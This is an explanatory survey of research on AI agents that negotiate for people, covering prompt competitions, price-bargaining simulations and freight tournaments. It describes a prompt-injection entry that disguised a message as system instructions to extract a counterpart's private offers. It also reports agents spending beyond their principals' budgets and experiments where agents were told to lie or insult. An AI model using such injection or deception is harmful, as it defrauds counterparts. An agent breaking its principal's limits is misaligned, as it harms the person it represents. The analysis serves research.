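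### Testing whether an agent understands its principal

Many governments license human agents such as lawyers and estate agents, who also owe duties to their clients. In its report on Project Deal, Anthropic said that the policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet". Licensing AI models as human agents are licensed would address only part of the problem that Project Swap exposed, because a model might pass every general test of negotiation and still misunderstand what its next customer wants. Licensing exams for estate agents have the same limitation, since they test whether an agent knows the rules of the trade, not whether she has understood what a particular family wants from a house.

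The service could use the ranking exercise as a more direct check. Before an agent trades, it and its principal would each rank a few items they had not discussed, and the service would compare the two lists. An agent whose list differed too much from its principal's would have to ask more questions or get approval for each deal.

A test with ten items is rather crude. To keep the chance of passing by guesswork below 4%, the pass mark would have to be 33 of the 45 pairs, or about 73%. If every agent had the same underlying accuracy as the average in Project Swap, only about one in six would pass. That might be the right outcome, since an agent that understands its principal so poorly perhaps shouldn't trade unsupervised. But a test this short would also fail some good agents through bad luck. A longer test would be fairer to them, but it would mean more work for the principal, and avoiding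 work was presumably the reason for delegating. Shahidi and colleagues describe this trade-off as the basic choice facing users of agents, who accept somewhat worse decisions in return for less effort.

For a small swap, a person who has ranked all the available books doesn't need the test, because the agent can use the ranking. The test becomes useful when there are thousands of items, too many for anyone to rank. The principal could rank twenty, and the service could show the agent ten of them and test it on the other ten. This would measure whether the agent can apply what it has learned to items its principal has never mentioned to it, as it will have to do in a large market.

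The stakes should determine how strictly an agent's knowledge of its principal is tested. Someone who ends up with the wrong paperback loses little, so a five-minute chat and 61% agreement may be good enough. Before an agent makes an offer on a house or a long supply contract, the principal should read and correct a written summary of what the agent thinks they want. Testing the agent's knowledge of the principal's tastes would still not show whether it could keep a secret or recognise a false claim.

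## The MIT competition between written strategies

In Project Deal, Claude wrote each agent's instructions after talking to the participant for a few minutes. In a February 2025 competition at MIT to see whose agent negotiated best, people wrote the instructions themselves, often in great detail. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) analysed the competition's 180,098 negotiations and found that the instructions made a large difference. MIT's publicity took the results as advice to be nice, but the reasons for the difference are less simple.

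### One model, hundreds of strategies

The format comes from tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Experts sent him computer strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by exploiting the other but both do better if both cooperate. Every strategy played every other. At MIT, the strategies were prompts in ordinary language. Entrants practised on the sale of a used lamp, and 254 of them entered a preliminary round about a used table. After seeing their results, 197 people entered the final with a prompt that had to work in any role.

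The final had three exercises. In the simplest, a buyer and a seller haggled over a used chair. The buyer could get a similar chair from a shop for $120 and the seller could sell his chair back for $40, so the surplus was $80. The other two, an employment contract and a lease, each covered several issues, so agents could create value by trading concessions.

Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that newer models have since surpassed. In each exercise, agents using each prompt negotiated twice against every other prompt, once in each role, for 392 negotiations per prompt. Because the agents had the same model, the same goods and nearly the same opponents, differences in their average results come almost entirely from what people wrote. In the chair sale, average gains ranged from $9.80 with the worst prompt to $49.13 with the best, and in the lease negotiation, average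 scores ranged from 1,378 to 2,460 points.

### Four measures that mostly count deals

The organisers judged agents on four criteria. Value claimed was an agent's own gain, measured as the difference between the price and its best alternative in the chair sale, and as its points in the two contract exercises. Value created was the two sides' combined points. Subjective value was the AI counterpart's opinion of the outcome, the process, the relationship and its fairness, given in a standard questionnaire. Efficiency was the number of messages needed to reach agreement.

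Asking a language model how it feels about a negotiation is an odd way to measure satisfaction, so the researchers tested the method. They had an AI read 228 transcripts involving human negotiators and answer the questionnaire as each person might. Its answers correlated with the people's own answers at 0.58, so they accounted for about a third of the variation in what people reported.

A failed negotiation earned an agent nothing in the chair sale and 500 points in the other exercises, where the maximum was 3,500. Agents failed to agree in 32% of chair sales, 31% of employment negotiations and 37% of lease negotiations. Failing to agree was always a mistake in the chair sale, since any price between $40 and $120 would have left both sides better off.

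These failures also account for most of the differences in the other measures. When two agents agreed on an employment contract, their combined score was about 4,300 points and typically varied by only about 2%. For leases it was about 5,500, with a variation of 5%. Prompts therefore "created value" mainly by helping agents reach a deal at all. Counterparts' ratings on a seven-point scale clustered around 5.7 after a chair sale but averaged, by a rough calculation, about 3.4 after a failure.

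### Scoring the prompts for warmth and dominance

To find out what kinds of prompt did well, the researchers had GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, score each one from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant being friendly, sympathetic and understanding of the other side's needs, while dominance meant being assertive and pressing one's own interests. A prompt could score high on both. For example, Therapist 2.0, which told its agent to build rapport with the counterpart and then use everything it learned to get the most out of the deal, scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance.

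GPT-4.5 scored each prompt only once. One of the researchers rated a random fifth of the prompts as a check, and the two sets of scores agreed well, at 0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. That agreement does not show that the scores measured the right things. The guidance to GPT-4.5 listed setting an opening price and using one's alternatives as examples of dominance, but any competent negotiator does both. Its examples of warmth included ways to improve the counterpart's subjective value, which is one of the outcomes the researchers then used warmth to predict.

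The scores also describe the prompt rather than the agent's behaviour, and the warmth scale counts feigned kindness as much as real kindness. A prompt called Mr. Nice Guy, which also scored 95 for warmth, told its agent to "sincerely act as though you're not thinking of your own gain". It suggested dangling favours such as a free website, in the hope of getting the goods for nothing.

Warmth was not randomly assigned, either. People who wrote warm prompts may also have written more careful ones. One entrant wrote only "Be the worst negotiator possible", which scored 0 for both traits. An entry like that makes cold prompts look less effective for reasons unrelated to coldness.

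### What the two traits were worth

The table shows the estimated effect of a prompt scoring 50 points higher on one trait while the other stays the same. It lists results for all negotiations, including failed ones, separately from results for completed deals only. An asterisk marks an estimate that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Exercise (average gain) | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all negotiations | Dominance, deals only |
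|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table, preliminary ($37) | +$6 | −$6 | −$1* | +$0.50* |
| Chair ($28) | +$3 | −$1* | +$3 | +$4 |
| Employment (1,634 points) | +112 | −33 | +26* | +28 |
| Lease (1,900 points) | +226 | −90 | −17* | +10* |

Warm prompts did better overall because they reached more deals. A 50-point increase in warmth was associated with a deal rate roughly 10 percentage points higher in the final and about 20 points higher in the preliminary round. Warm agents asked more questions and thanked their counterparts more often, which may have kept conversations going. But when they reached a deal, they usually got less out of it.

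A warm agent can take a smaller share of each deal and still earn more on average because it closes more deals. In an example with figures close to those for the lease, a cool agent signs a lease in 57% of its negotiations and earns 2,765 points from each lease, while a warm agent signs one in 69% and earns 2,675. If both get 500 points when talks fail, the cool agent averages 1,791 points per negotiation and the warm one 2,001.

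Warmth raised the total for the same reason. Fifty more points of warmth went with about 340 more points of combined value in the employment exercise, where the average was about 3,270, and about 520 more in the lease exercise, where the average was about 3,810. Warm agents lost fewer deals, but they were no better at spotting a trade like the desk buyer's fast delivery. Among completed deals, warmth made no detectable difference to the total.

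Warmth helped the other side more than the warm agent. In the lease exercise, 50 points of warmth earned an agent about 230 points and its counterpart about 325, and the counterpart also gained more in the other exercises. This is probably because warmth leads to extra deals, which help both sides, but the warm agent concedes part of its share. Warmth may therefore suit a principal who wants an agreement more than one who mainly wants to beat the other side.

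Dominance had no detectable effect on the deal rate in the final. In the preliminary round's table sale, dominance on one side was associated with fewer deals, while dominance on the other made no detectable difference. In the chair sale, the dominant agent gained $4 per deal and its counterpart lost $4. Dominance also lengthened conversations by about two messages. It slightly reduced the total value of a deal, by at most 17 points on a lease worth about 5,500.

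Counterparts rated warm agents higher, by about a quarter of a point in the chair sale and half a point in the other exercises. Among completed deals, the difference was two hundredths of a point or less, so the ratings depended on whether the agents reached a deal and hardly at all on warmth.

Warmth and dominance are poor predictors of how a single negotiation will turn out. Together they explained 1% or less of the variation in what agents earned, because much depended on the opponent and on whether the two reached a deal. The effects look bigger when compared with the spread between prompts. In the lease exercise, the 226-point difference associated with a warmer prompt is about one standard deviation of the prompts' average scores.

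### Did agents punish ruthlessness?

MIT Sloan's press release *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) announced the paper's publication in the journal PNAS. Its main example is a prompt called The Art of the Deal, which told its agent to lie, threaten and win at any cost. The prompt scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth. According to the press release, other agents routinely walked away because of its tactics.

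The sample conversation that Vaccaro and colleagues print suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the seller asked too much. The Art of the Deal, selling the chair, refused to go below $140. The buyer could get a similar chair at the shop for $120 and offered that much, which would have given the seller the entire $80 surplus. The seller called the offer laughable, and the buyer left for the shop. A polite seller who held out for $140 should have lost the sale too.

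In another sample conversation, Therapist 2.0 sold the chair for $126 after adding a previously unmentioned cushion. Its buyer also knew about the $120 chair at the shop, so it overpaid unless the cushion was worth at least $6. In this case, the friendly agent got its counterpart to accept a deal that the rude agent's counterpart had sensibly refused.

The exercises were also unusually favourable to agents that tend to agree. Each one contained a deal worth making, so a high deal rate was a sign of skill, but it wouldn't be in settings where an agent should refuse some deals. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, adds in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when power is very unequal, because a party with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating however coldly the other side behaves.

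Vaccaro compares the success of warm agents to that of the "nice" strategies in Axelrod's tournaments, but the resemblance is loose. A nice strategy never betrayed the other player first, and it did well because the same players met repeatedly and could retaliate. The MIT agents negotiated each deal as a one-off. Warmth helped within a single conversation, but the competition did not test what happens when agents remember each other.

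Many entrants seem to have drawn the wrong lesson from the preliminary round. In that round, agents with warm prompts made more money, while dominant prompts brought no detectable gain. Yet the 157 entrants whose prompts the researchers could compare across both rounds made them less warm and more dominant, on average, for the final. The researchers suspect that competitive pressure led to the change. If firms respond to competition in the same way, they may make their agents tougher even where that loses them deals.

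### Written reasoning and a request for secrets

The overall winner, NegoMate, had its agent prepare before negotiating. The agent had to write out its role, rank its objectives, set an acceptable price range and a walk-away point, and guess the counterpart's priorities. It then summarised its opening position, planned concessions and bottom line. This technique, chain-of-thought prompting, has a model write intermediate steps before it answers. The prompt also included safeguards to hide these notes from the counterpart.

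NegoMate earned the most points of any prompt in the contract exercises, came second for counterparts' ratings and third for value created. Its preparation followed standard advice from negotiation textbooks, but not always well. When selling a chair, it planned in its notes to refuse anything below $100, although its alternative was to sell to a shop for $40. It got the $100, but if the buyer had insisted on $90, sticking to that plan would have cost it $50.

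One successful entry is weak evidence for written reasoning in general. NegoMate also had a detailed preparation framework and an instruction to let the other side name a price first, and any of these could explain its success. A better test would run the same prompt with and without the written reasoning. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test such tactics systematically. Many newer models reason before answering without being told to, so an instruction to reason in writing probably adds less now than it did for GPT-4o-mini.

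Another entry, Inject+Voss, used prompt injection. It sent the counterpart a message that looked like part of the system's instructions, asked for its private fallback offers and falsely promised to keep them confidential. If the counterpart complied, the agent accepted the best of those offers. Otherwise, it responded to each proposal by asking how it could possibly accept, a tactic from the negotiation writer Chris Voss. The false promise might also fool a person who thought it came from a neutral mediator, but disguising the message as system instructions exploited a weakness specific to language models. In the researchers' example, a chair buyer revealed that it would pay up to $120, and the seller immediately accepted that price, gaining the full $80.

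Taivo Pungas, the Pactum executive who wrote the entry, says in *How I Negotiated My Way To Being ‘Most Valuable’* that it placed first for claiming value, while Vaccaro and colleagues put it second. The organisers let its results stand and discussed the entry as a finding about AI negotiation, not as cheating. It did not win overall because their combined ranking also counted counterparts' ratings, where it came in the bottom 12%.

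Vaccaro and colleagues take that low rating as a sign that exploitation damages relationships between machines as it does between people. But the rating may just reflect failed negotiations, because counterparts' ratings depended almost entirely on whether they got a deal. When the trick failed, the agent was supposed to reject every offer until it had heard the same one five times in a row. A counterpart that gave up its secret also had no obvious way of knowing what the secret was worth to the other side.

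Counting the counterpart's opinion discouraged such tactics in the competition, but it would do little to prevent them in a one-off sale where the attacker keeps the money. Protection there has to come from the targeted agent's defences or from rules that bind both sides.

### Why instructions mattered more here than in Project Deal

Aggressive instructions had no detectable benefit in Project Deal, and in Project Swap the instructions mattered less than the model. At MIT, the average gain from negotiating over the same chair was $10 or $49, depending on the prompt. In a 2025 paper, Imas, Lee and Misra also found that traits of the people the agents represented carried over into the results. The experiments compared different things, so these findings conflict less than they appear to.

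The MIT organisers used one model throughout, so their results cannot show whether a better model would have mattered more than a better prompt. Anthropic compared models as well as instructions. The choice of model could matter most even if a good prompt greatly improves the results of any given model.

The MIT organisers also set up their agents to follow the prompts closely. They chose GPT-4o-mini partly because it followed instructions well in pilot tests, and they used a setting that reduced random variation. Before each entrant's text, they told the model to forget anything it knew about negotiation and base its behaviour entirely on the advice that followed. In the pilot tests, this preface made agents much more likely to follow the prompt. A commercial agent would normally keep its own bargaining habits, which would limit the effect of a customer's wording.

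The instructions in Project Deal and the MIT competition also differed in kind. Brian, in Project Deal, told his agent to negotiate hard and start low. MIT entrants could write several pages of procedure, and their entries ranged from a plan for preparing every negotiation to a request to fail. The closest MIT equivalent to Brian's request is a higher score for dominance. In the chair sale, 50 points of dominance were worth about $3, a small part of the $39 gap between the best and worst prompts. The best-known successes did more than set a tone, since NegoMate used a method and Inject+Voss used a trick. Two entries can't prove that instructions about what to do matter more than instructions about tone, but they are consistent with that idea.

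Project Deal could also have missed an effect of that size. Its estimate for aggressive buyers is uncertain by about $4 in either direction, so a real saving of $3 would be consistent with the data. The MIT researchers had tens of thousands of negotiations per exercise, so they could detect differences too small to show up in a single office market.

Tone may matter less in a market with many traders. In the MIT competition, each pair had one chance to agree, and warmth helped mainly by keeping talks from ending without a deal. In Project Deal, a seller who drove one buyer away could still sell to the next, so warmth made less difference.

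The finding of Imas, Lee and Misra raises a different possibility, that results depend on who writes the instructions. When people write their own, a timid person may produce a timid agent. In Project Deal, Claude wrote the prompts, which may have evened out some of the differences between people. The MIT data could help test this, because entrants completed personality questionnaires with extra questions on assertiveness and compassion. But the published regressions use the traits of the prompts, so they can't be used to tell whether assertive people wrote more assertive agents. If they did, delegation would preserve some of the advantages of confident negotiators, and a service that drafts instructions for its customers could reduce those advantages.

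## Price bargaining in simulated shops and supply chains

Every exercise in the MIT competition contained a deal worth making, but real shoppers often want things they can't afford, and a good agent then makes no deal. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had AI agents haggle over consumer goods and made some purchases impossible. Neither side tried to trick the other, yet some buyer agents spent money their principals didn't have and some seller agents agreed to sell at a loss.

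### A list price, a cost and a budget

The goods were cars, electronics and homes with real list prices. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, estimated what each had cost the seller. Both agents knew the list price, but only the seller knew the cost and only the buyer knew its budget. The seller had to get the highest price it could without going below cost, and the buyer had to get the lowest price it could within its budget. Each negotiation could last up to 30 rounds. The researchers ran each one with five different budgets, shown below for a Toyota Camry.

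| Budget | For the Camry | Prices within both limits |
|---|---|---|
| 120% of list price | $32,394 | $21,596 to $32,394 |
| List price | $26,995 | $21,596 to $26,995 |
| Halfway between list price and cost | $24,296 | $21,596 to $24,296 |
| Cost | $21,596 | $21,596 only |
| 80% of cost | $17,277 | none |

Nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba played both roles against each other and against themselves. They ranged from GPT-3.5, already old at the time, to o3, a leading model of early 2025, and newer models have since replaced them all.

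The main measure is the price reduction rate, the percentage by which the final price falls below the list price. A Camry listed at about $27,000 that sells for $24,296 has a rate of 10%. A higher rate favors the buyer. For sellers, the researchers also added up each model's profit (price minus cost) over all completed sales and compared it with GPT-3.5's, which was the lowest.

On price, o3 did best in both roles, followed by GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and GPT-3.5 did worst. But o3 closed fewer deals than average at every budget. GPT-4.1 made the most total profit, followed by DeepSeek-R1, with 13.3 and 12 times as much as GPT-3.5 respectively. GPT-4o-mini had the highest margin per sale but sold too little to make a large total profit. Because the totals are in dollars, one house can count for more than dozens of cars, so a model that sold property well could have the highest total while doing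 worse on everything else.

The seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's did. Changing the buyer's model when GPT-3.5 was selling moved the average discount by only 2.6 percentage points, compared with up to 14.9 points for changing the seller's model when GPT-3.5 was buying. This imbalance may come from the set-up, since a better model helped buyers and sellers about equally in Project Deal. The buyer here did not know how far below the list price the seller could go, so the price depended mostly on the seller's willingness to concede.

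Zhu and colleagues estimated what a weaker agent costs its principal by comparing 39 negotiations that ended in a deal under every pairing they examined. Against DeepSeek-R1 as the seller, buyers with weaker models paid 1% to 2% more than a buyer with DeepSeek-R1. Sellers with weaker models received 7% to 14% less. They call the second figure lost profit, but it is a percentage of the price, and the percentage loss of profit is much larger. If the Camry followed the average discounts, a seller with DeepSeek-R1 would get $25,346 and make $3,750, while a seller with GPT-3.5 would get $22,311 and make $715.

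### Breaking a clear limit

The table shows how often each model agreed to pay more than its budget when buying and to accept less than its cost when selling. Both figures are percentages of all negotiations, including those that ended without a deal.

| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
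| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |

The averages understate how often buyers overspent on tighter budgets, because they include negotiations where the buyer could afford the list price, and no model went over budget in those. Over the three tighter budgets alone, the overspending rate works out to about 20% for Qwen2.5-7B and 5% for o4-mini. When the budget was below the seller's cost, any deal had to be over budget or below cost, and a Camry sold for $19,000 would have been both. In those negotiations, Qwen2.5-7B sold below cost almost 18.5% of the time.

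Stanford HAI's article *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an AI agent shopping for a buyer who had $500 to spend on an iPhone that normally sells for about $1,000. The agent negotiated the price down to $900 and accepted, going $400 over budget. It followed the instruction to get a discount but not the budget limit, which should have taken priority.

Although o3 got the best prices, it went over budget more than seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini. Zhu and colleagues combined several kinds of failure into one index and found that stronger negotiators tended to fail less (a correlation of −0.67), but the correlation is based on few models and leaves room for exceptions like o3.

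Firmer wording may help agents keep to their price limits. In the first trials of *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024), seller agents using Gemini 1.0 Ultra, an early Google model, tended to compromise on their minimum price and sometimes treated it as a target. They almost never did so once the instructions repeated that the minimum was absolute. But in the shop simulation, several models exceeded the buyer's budget even though their instructions warned against it three times. A payment system that refuses any charge over $500 would be safer, since it works whether or not the model obeys.

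### How a buyer ends up paying more than the list price

When the budget was 20% above the list price, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and the two Qwen models sometimes paid more than the list price. Zhu and colleagues read a sample of these conversations and found that many followed the same steps. The example below shows those steps with invented offers for the Camry.

The buyer says it likes the car and asks whether the price is negotiable. The seller asks how much it can spend. The buyer replies that it has $32,394, although it was told to keep its budget private unless disclosure was necessary. The seller then stops basing its price on the list price and offers the car at $31,500, "comfortably within your budget". The buyer accepts because it can afford the car, and its principal pays $4,505 more than the advertised price.

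In this exchange, the seller asked a question that any car dealer might ask, without lying or applying pressure. The instruction not to reveal the budget "unless necessary" was part of the problem, because a direct question can easily make disclosure seem necessary. The more basic mistake was to treat the budget as a reservation price. The price at which to walk away was anything above the advertised $26,995, and telling an agent only what its principal can afford does not give it that limit.

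Buyers with generous budgets also negotiated smaller discounts off the list price, and often accepted the first offer they could afford. The average discount varied by nearly nine percentage points across budgets. Part of that gap may exist because buyers who can't afford the list price can only buy at a discount. Comparing the two highest budgets is fairer because both could cover the full price.

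Other buyers failed because they would not stop bargaining. The researchers counted a deadlock whenever 30 rounds passed without a deal or a clear refusal. Deadlocks were most common with weaker models on low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B, which kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its final one. A buyer with $17,277 for a Camry that cost the seller $21,596 should have found out within a few messages that it couldn't afford the car, and left.

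### What perfectly rational negotiators would do

In the shop simulation, an agent that stayed within its limits could still have bargained badly. Liang and Xu used a stricter standard in their simulated supply contracts: they compared agents to perfectly rational negotiators who had the same information.

In their game, a factory makes goods for $30 each and a shop resells them for $60. The shop knows whether demand is high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. The factory knows only that the two are equally likely. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds, and earn nothing if they don't agree. Their combined expected profit is highest when the order equals average demand. After allowing for unsold goods, it is then about $2,160 when demand is high and $960 when it is low.

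A factory that knew demand was high would ask for more money, so a shop with high demand gains by claiming that demand is low. A shop with low demand truthfully says the same thing, so the factory can't tell the two apart by what they say. The shop with low demand can support its claim by proposing an order so small that a shop with high demand would lose too much business by copying it. If the factory makes the first offer, it can propose a large order that only a shop with high demand would accept, and treat a refusal as evidence of low demand.

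The theoretical benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which neither side can improve its plan given the other's and each revises its beliefs consistently after every offer. If the shop opens, its first proposal reveals its demand and the factory accepts. If the factory opens, a shop with high demand accepts at once, and one with low demand makes a counteroffer that the factory accepts in round two. The half of negotiations that the shop opens should therefore take one round and the half that the factory opens should average 1.5, which gives 1.25 overall. Both sides also know that some deal is worthwhile, so a well-known impossibility theorem about bargaining with private values doesn't apply.

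In the main experiment, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each negotiated with copies of themselves, 2,160 times in all. They agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the attainable surplus, but took 2.98 rounds on average. Nearly two thirds of the lost surplus was due to contracts with poor terms, about a quarter to failed negotiations, and the rest to contracts that lost money for one side.

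The opening offers help explain the extra rounds. Shops that made the first offer asked for about 78 units when demand was high and 42 when it was low, much as the theory predicts. Factories that made the first offer proposed about 60 units on average, which suited neither shops with high demand nor those with low demand.

### What the extra rounds cost

Liang and Xu gave each agent a discount factor, which reduces the value of a deal with every extra round. At a factor of 0.9, a $1,000 deal is worth $900 in the second round and $810 in the third. When both agents had this factor, they took 3.39 rounds on average, compared with a predicted 1.25. The deal is worth about $777 at 3.39 rounds (1,000 × 0.9^2.39) and $974 at 1.25 rounds (1,000 × 0.9^0.25), so the delay removes about a fifth of the value. Across all the combinations of discount factors tested, discounting removed between 21% and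 34% of the attainable surplus.

Discounting the surplus for delay changes which agents rank highest. Before discounting, the leading models captured 98.9% of the surplus and the weakest group 91.0%. But the leading models took longer, and after discounting both groups captured about 65%. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, one of the leading models, averaged 3.75 rounds and fell to 50.8%, the lowest of the nine models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the weakest group, averaged 2.45 rounds and kept 79.3%.

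Nobody measured these discount factors in a real business, and Liang and Xu present discounting as a stress test. Two agents can exchange offers in seconds, so a third round may barely reduce the value of a deal. If so, 95.4% is the more relevant figure. Extra rounds reduce the value more when each one involves something slow, such as a manager approving every offer. Firms that begin cautiously, like the customers Keil described at Lio, may therefore lose the most value when an agent uses more rounds.

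### Contracts that lose money

The loss-making contracts came mainly from two models that answer without reasoning first. They resulted from 36.2% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations and 20.0% of Qwen2.5-14B's. The rate was 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can reason before it answers, and zero when the leading models negotiated with copies of themselves. The two worst models were also the oldest, so it's unclear from this experiment how much of the improvement is due to reasoning.

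Buyers lost money more often than sellers, 5.1% of the time compared with 1.4%. The factory only has to check that the payment covers $30 a unit, while the shop has to work out how much it can expect to sell. If a shop with low demand buys 40 units for $2,200, it should expect to sell about 36 of them at $60 each, for $2,160, and so lose $40. The average is below 40 because the shop sells fewer in a poor season and has no more than 40 to sell in a good one. The shop might miss this loss if it assumes it will sell all 40 for $2,400. In most of the loss-making contracts, the buyer paid more than its expected revenue.

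### Who got the surplus

In theory, the more patient side gets more of the surplus because it loses less by waiting. The agents followed this pattern only partly. A very impatient buyer facing a patient seller should have received about 13% of the surplus but received 40.2%. A patient buyer facing a very impatient seller should have received about 91% but received 70.9%. Agents of every model reached splits closer to even than the theory predicts, which favours a principal in a hurry.

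Liang and Xu attribute 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share to patience, but the four factors in the analysis explained only about 15% of the variation between negotiations. The company that made the model was not one of the four factors, though the buyer's share varied considerably with it. When models negotiated with their own copies, buyers received on average 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's.

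If a model bargains against itself and its buyers get 70%, it could be a tough buyer or a soft seller. To find out which, the researchers paired the three companies' leading models with each other.

| Model | Average share as buyer | Average share as seller |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 67% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Max | about 60% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 43% |

Qwen3-Max, a leading model, left buyers almost three quarters of the surplus when it sold. This qualifies the lesson from Project Deal that a stronger model gets a better price. The lesson held within OpenAI's range, where GPT-5.2 outbargained the smaller GPT-5-mini as both buyer and seller, but it was less reliable across companies.

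All three models did better as buyers than as sellers. The experiment can't show whether the role itself caused this, because the buyer always had the private information and the two roles had different instructions. Giving the seller the private information in some negotiations would help. The content of that information had little effect on the division, since buyers with high and low demand got similar shares. Which side went first also made little difference.

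The differences between companies did not depend on persuasive language either, since they persisted when agents could exchange only numbers. Under that restriction, agreement fell to 96.4% and the captured surplus to 92.8%. At MIT, warm wording had prevented many negotiations from failing, but here very few failed in the first place.

A principal can also tell its agent to be more or less patient than the principal really is. Deng and colleagues found that plain words can have this effect when they told an agent that it was busy and wanted to close quickly. In the supply contracts, five of the nine models did better as buyers when their stated patience was lower than the principal's real patience. But the experiment also presented the stated figure to the counterpart as fact. A real firm would have to convince the other side, and announcing a false level of patience would be deception.

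### Language models against simpler programs

*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with conventional negotiating software in a simulated freight market, where shippers hire carriers to truck their goods. Each shipper negotiates a price with every carrier at the same time, and each side gets six moves. A matching procedure then pairs shippers with carriers, with shippers preferring the cheapest carriers and carriers preferring the best-paying shippers. An agent can therefore agree on a price and still lose the job to a rival.

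The main tournament had nine conventional programs. In a smaller market, the researchers tested nine language models one at a time, each alongside three of those programs on its own side:

- The rule-based program opened near its target, conceded in shrinking steps and became easier to satisfy as time ran out.
- The optimising program fitted a trend to the counterpart's offers, estimated what it would accept next and calculated the offer with the best expected result.
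- The imitating program had learned to copy the optimiser's offers and used a second learned model to decide when to accept.

The language models lost significantly to the optimiser and the imitator in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. Against the rule-based program, they lost ten, won four and had four inconclusive results. Two of the four wins mean little, because the rule-based carrier lost an average of $61 per negotiation and an agent without a job scored zero, so a model could beat it by rarely getting a job.

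The simple rules worked much better for shippers. In that role, the rule-based program averaged $1,163 in profit and significantly beat eight of the nine language models. The ninth, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, had the highest average at $1,264, but its lead over the programs could be due to chance.

Some deals failed for reasons unrelated to price. In one negotiation, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 acted as a shipper and could name an amount only when making an offer. On turn 3, it twice sent an acceptance with an amount attached before making an offer instead. On turn 7, it tried to accept when there was no offer it was allowed to accept, and again switched to making an offer. On turn 9, it sent an acceptance with the amount $3,022.19 three times, used up its retries and forfeited the deal. The largest DeepSeek model usually failed to answer within the 90-second limit and won only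 2.5% of its jobs, though it might have answered in time on a faster computer than the researchers' single workstation.

A simple program has clear advantages when the two sides are negotiating a single number and the principal can state exact limits. Its code can rule out illegal offers, and it calculates the next price instead of guessing it. The test also favored the programs. Their counterparts were programs too, whose concessions a trend line can follow. The conventional programs had information on how their other negotiations were going, while the language models' prompts covered only the current one. Each language model had only one prompt, and the MIT results show how much a prompt can matter. All nine language models dated from 2024 or early 2025, so their losses are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026. The researchers disclose that they work for a company that develops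 automated freight negotiation.

Conventional programs can also fail badly. One learned by trial and error in one-to-one negotiations, without rivals. As a carrier, it won jobs in 62% of negotiations in a balanced market but only 16% when shippers were scarce. Another version, trained against rivals, won jobs about 92% of the time as a carrier, but as a shipper it made the least profit of the nine agents in two of the three market conditions. In one negotiation the researchers traced, its opening offer was about 94% of the most it could pay, and the carrier accepted immediately.

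None of these programs could have asked the desk buyer whether she needed fast delivery. A language model could handle that conversation while a program calculated the offers and checked the limits. This would use each for what it does better, but the tournament did not test the combination.

### What an assigned budget leaves out

In these simulations, researchers gave each agent an exact budget or cost instead of having it represent a real person. Project Swap showed how much an agent can miss when it has to learn what a person wants from a short conversation. The simulations leave out that source of error, so their over-budget and below-cost rates measure only how often agents failed to follow clear instructions.

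Counting breaches of assigned limits also treats small and large mistakes the same. Paying $510 for a phone on a $500 budget counts as one breach, the same as paying $900. Many people would be happy to pay the extra $10, and some would be annoyed if the agent lost the phone over it. Similarly, a shop may sell below cost to clear old stock. In the consumer simulation, GPT-4o estimated the costs, so some recorded losses might have been profits at the true cost.

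Running thousands of negotiations doesn't solve this problem, because it makes the 98.9% agreement rate precise only for a simulation where a factory and a shop always have a worthwhile deal and nobody else to trade with. Liang and Xu made walking away worth nothing so that they could study bargaining on its own.

The simulated sellers also began each negotiation with no memory of earlier ones. Some happened to ask for the buyer's budget and got a higher price as a result. A real retailer could find that pattern in its own sales records and have its agent ask every customer for their budget.

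## Agents that deceive, pressure or sabotage

The sellers in the shop simulation exploited their buyers without being told to. In other experiments, researchers told one side to lie, beg, insult the other side or wreck the deal, and measured how this affected agents bargaining in good faith.

### Early tests with one hostile side

In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 play three bargaining games. In one, the first player held $100, and both players got nothing unless they agreed on a split. The first player always had plain instructions. The researchers told some second players to fake desperation and beg, and others to be cunning and insult their opponent. Each pairing played each game 80 times.

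A second player with plain instructions almost never got more than $50. A cunning one got the larger share in 82% of the games that had a winner, but this figure excludes draws, which include every game that ended without a deal. Its average over all games was about $49, much the same as a plain player's, because the larger shares it gained through its tactics were offset by the deals it lost through them. Begging was less risky, and feigned desperation could raise an agent's payoff by 20%.

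GPT-4 also had habits that a counterpart could exploit without saying anything false. In 100 simulated sales, the final price closely followed the seller's opening price (a rank correlation of 0.716), though some of that correlation may come from differences in the seller's costs, which could have raised both prices. Agents also tended to split the difference between the last two offers, even when they had no reason to. When Bianchi and colleagues had buyers value the goods at about ten times the seller's cost, 41% of those buyers answered the opening price with a higher one, compared with 11% of ordinary buyers.

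### One greedy party among six

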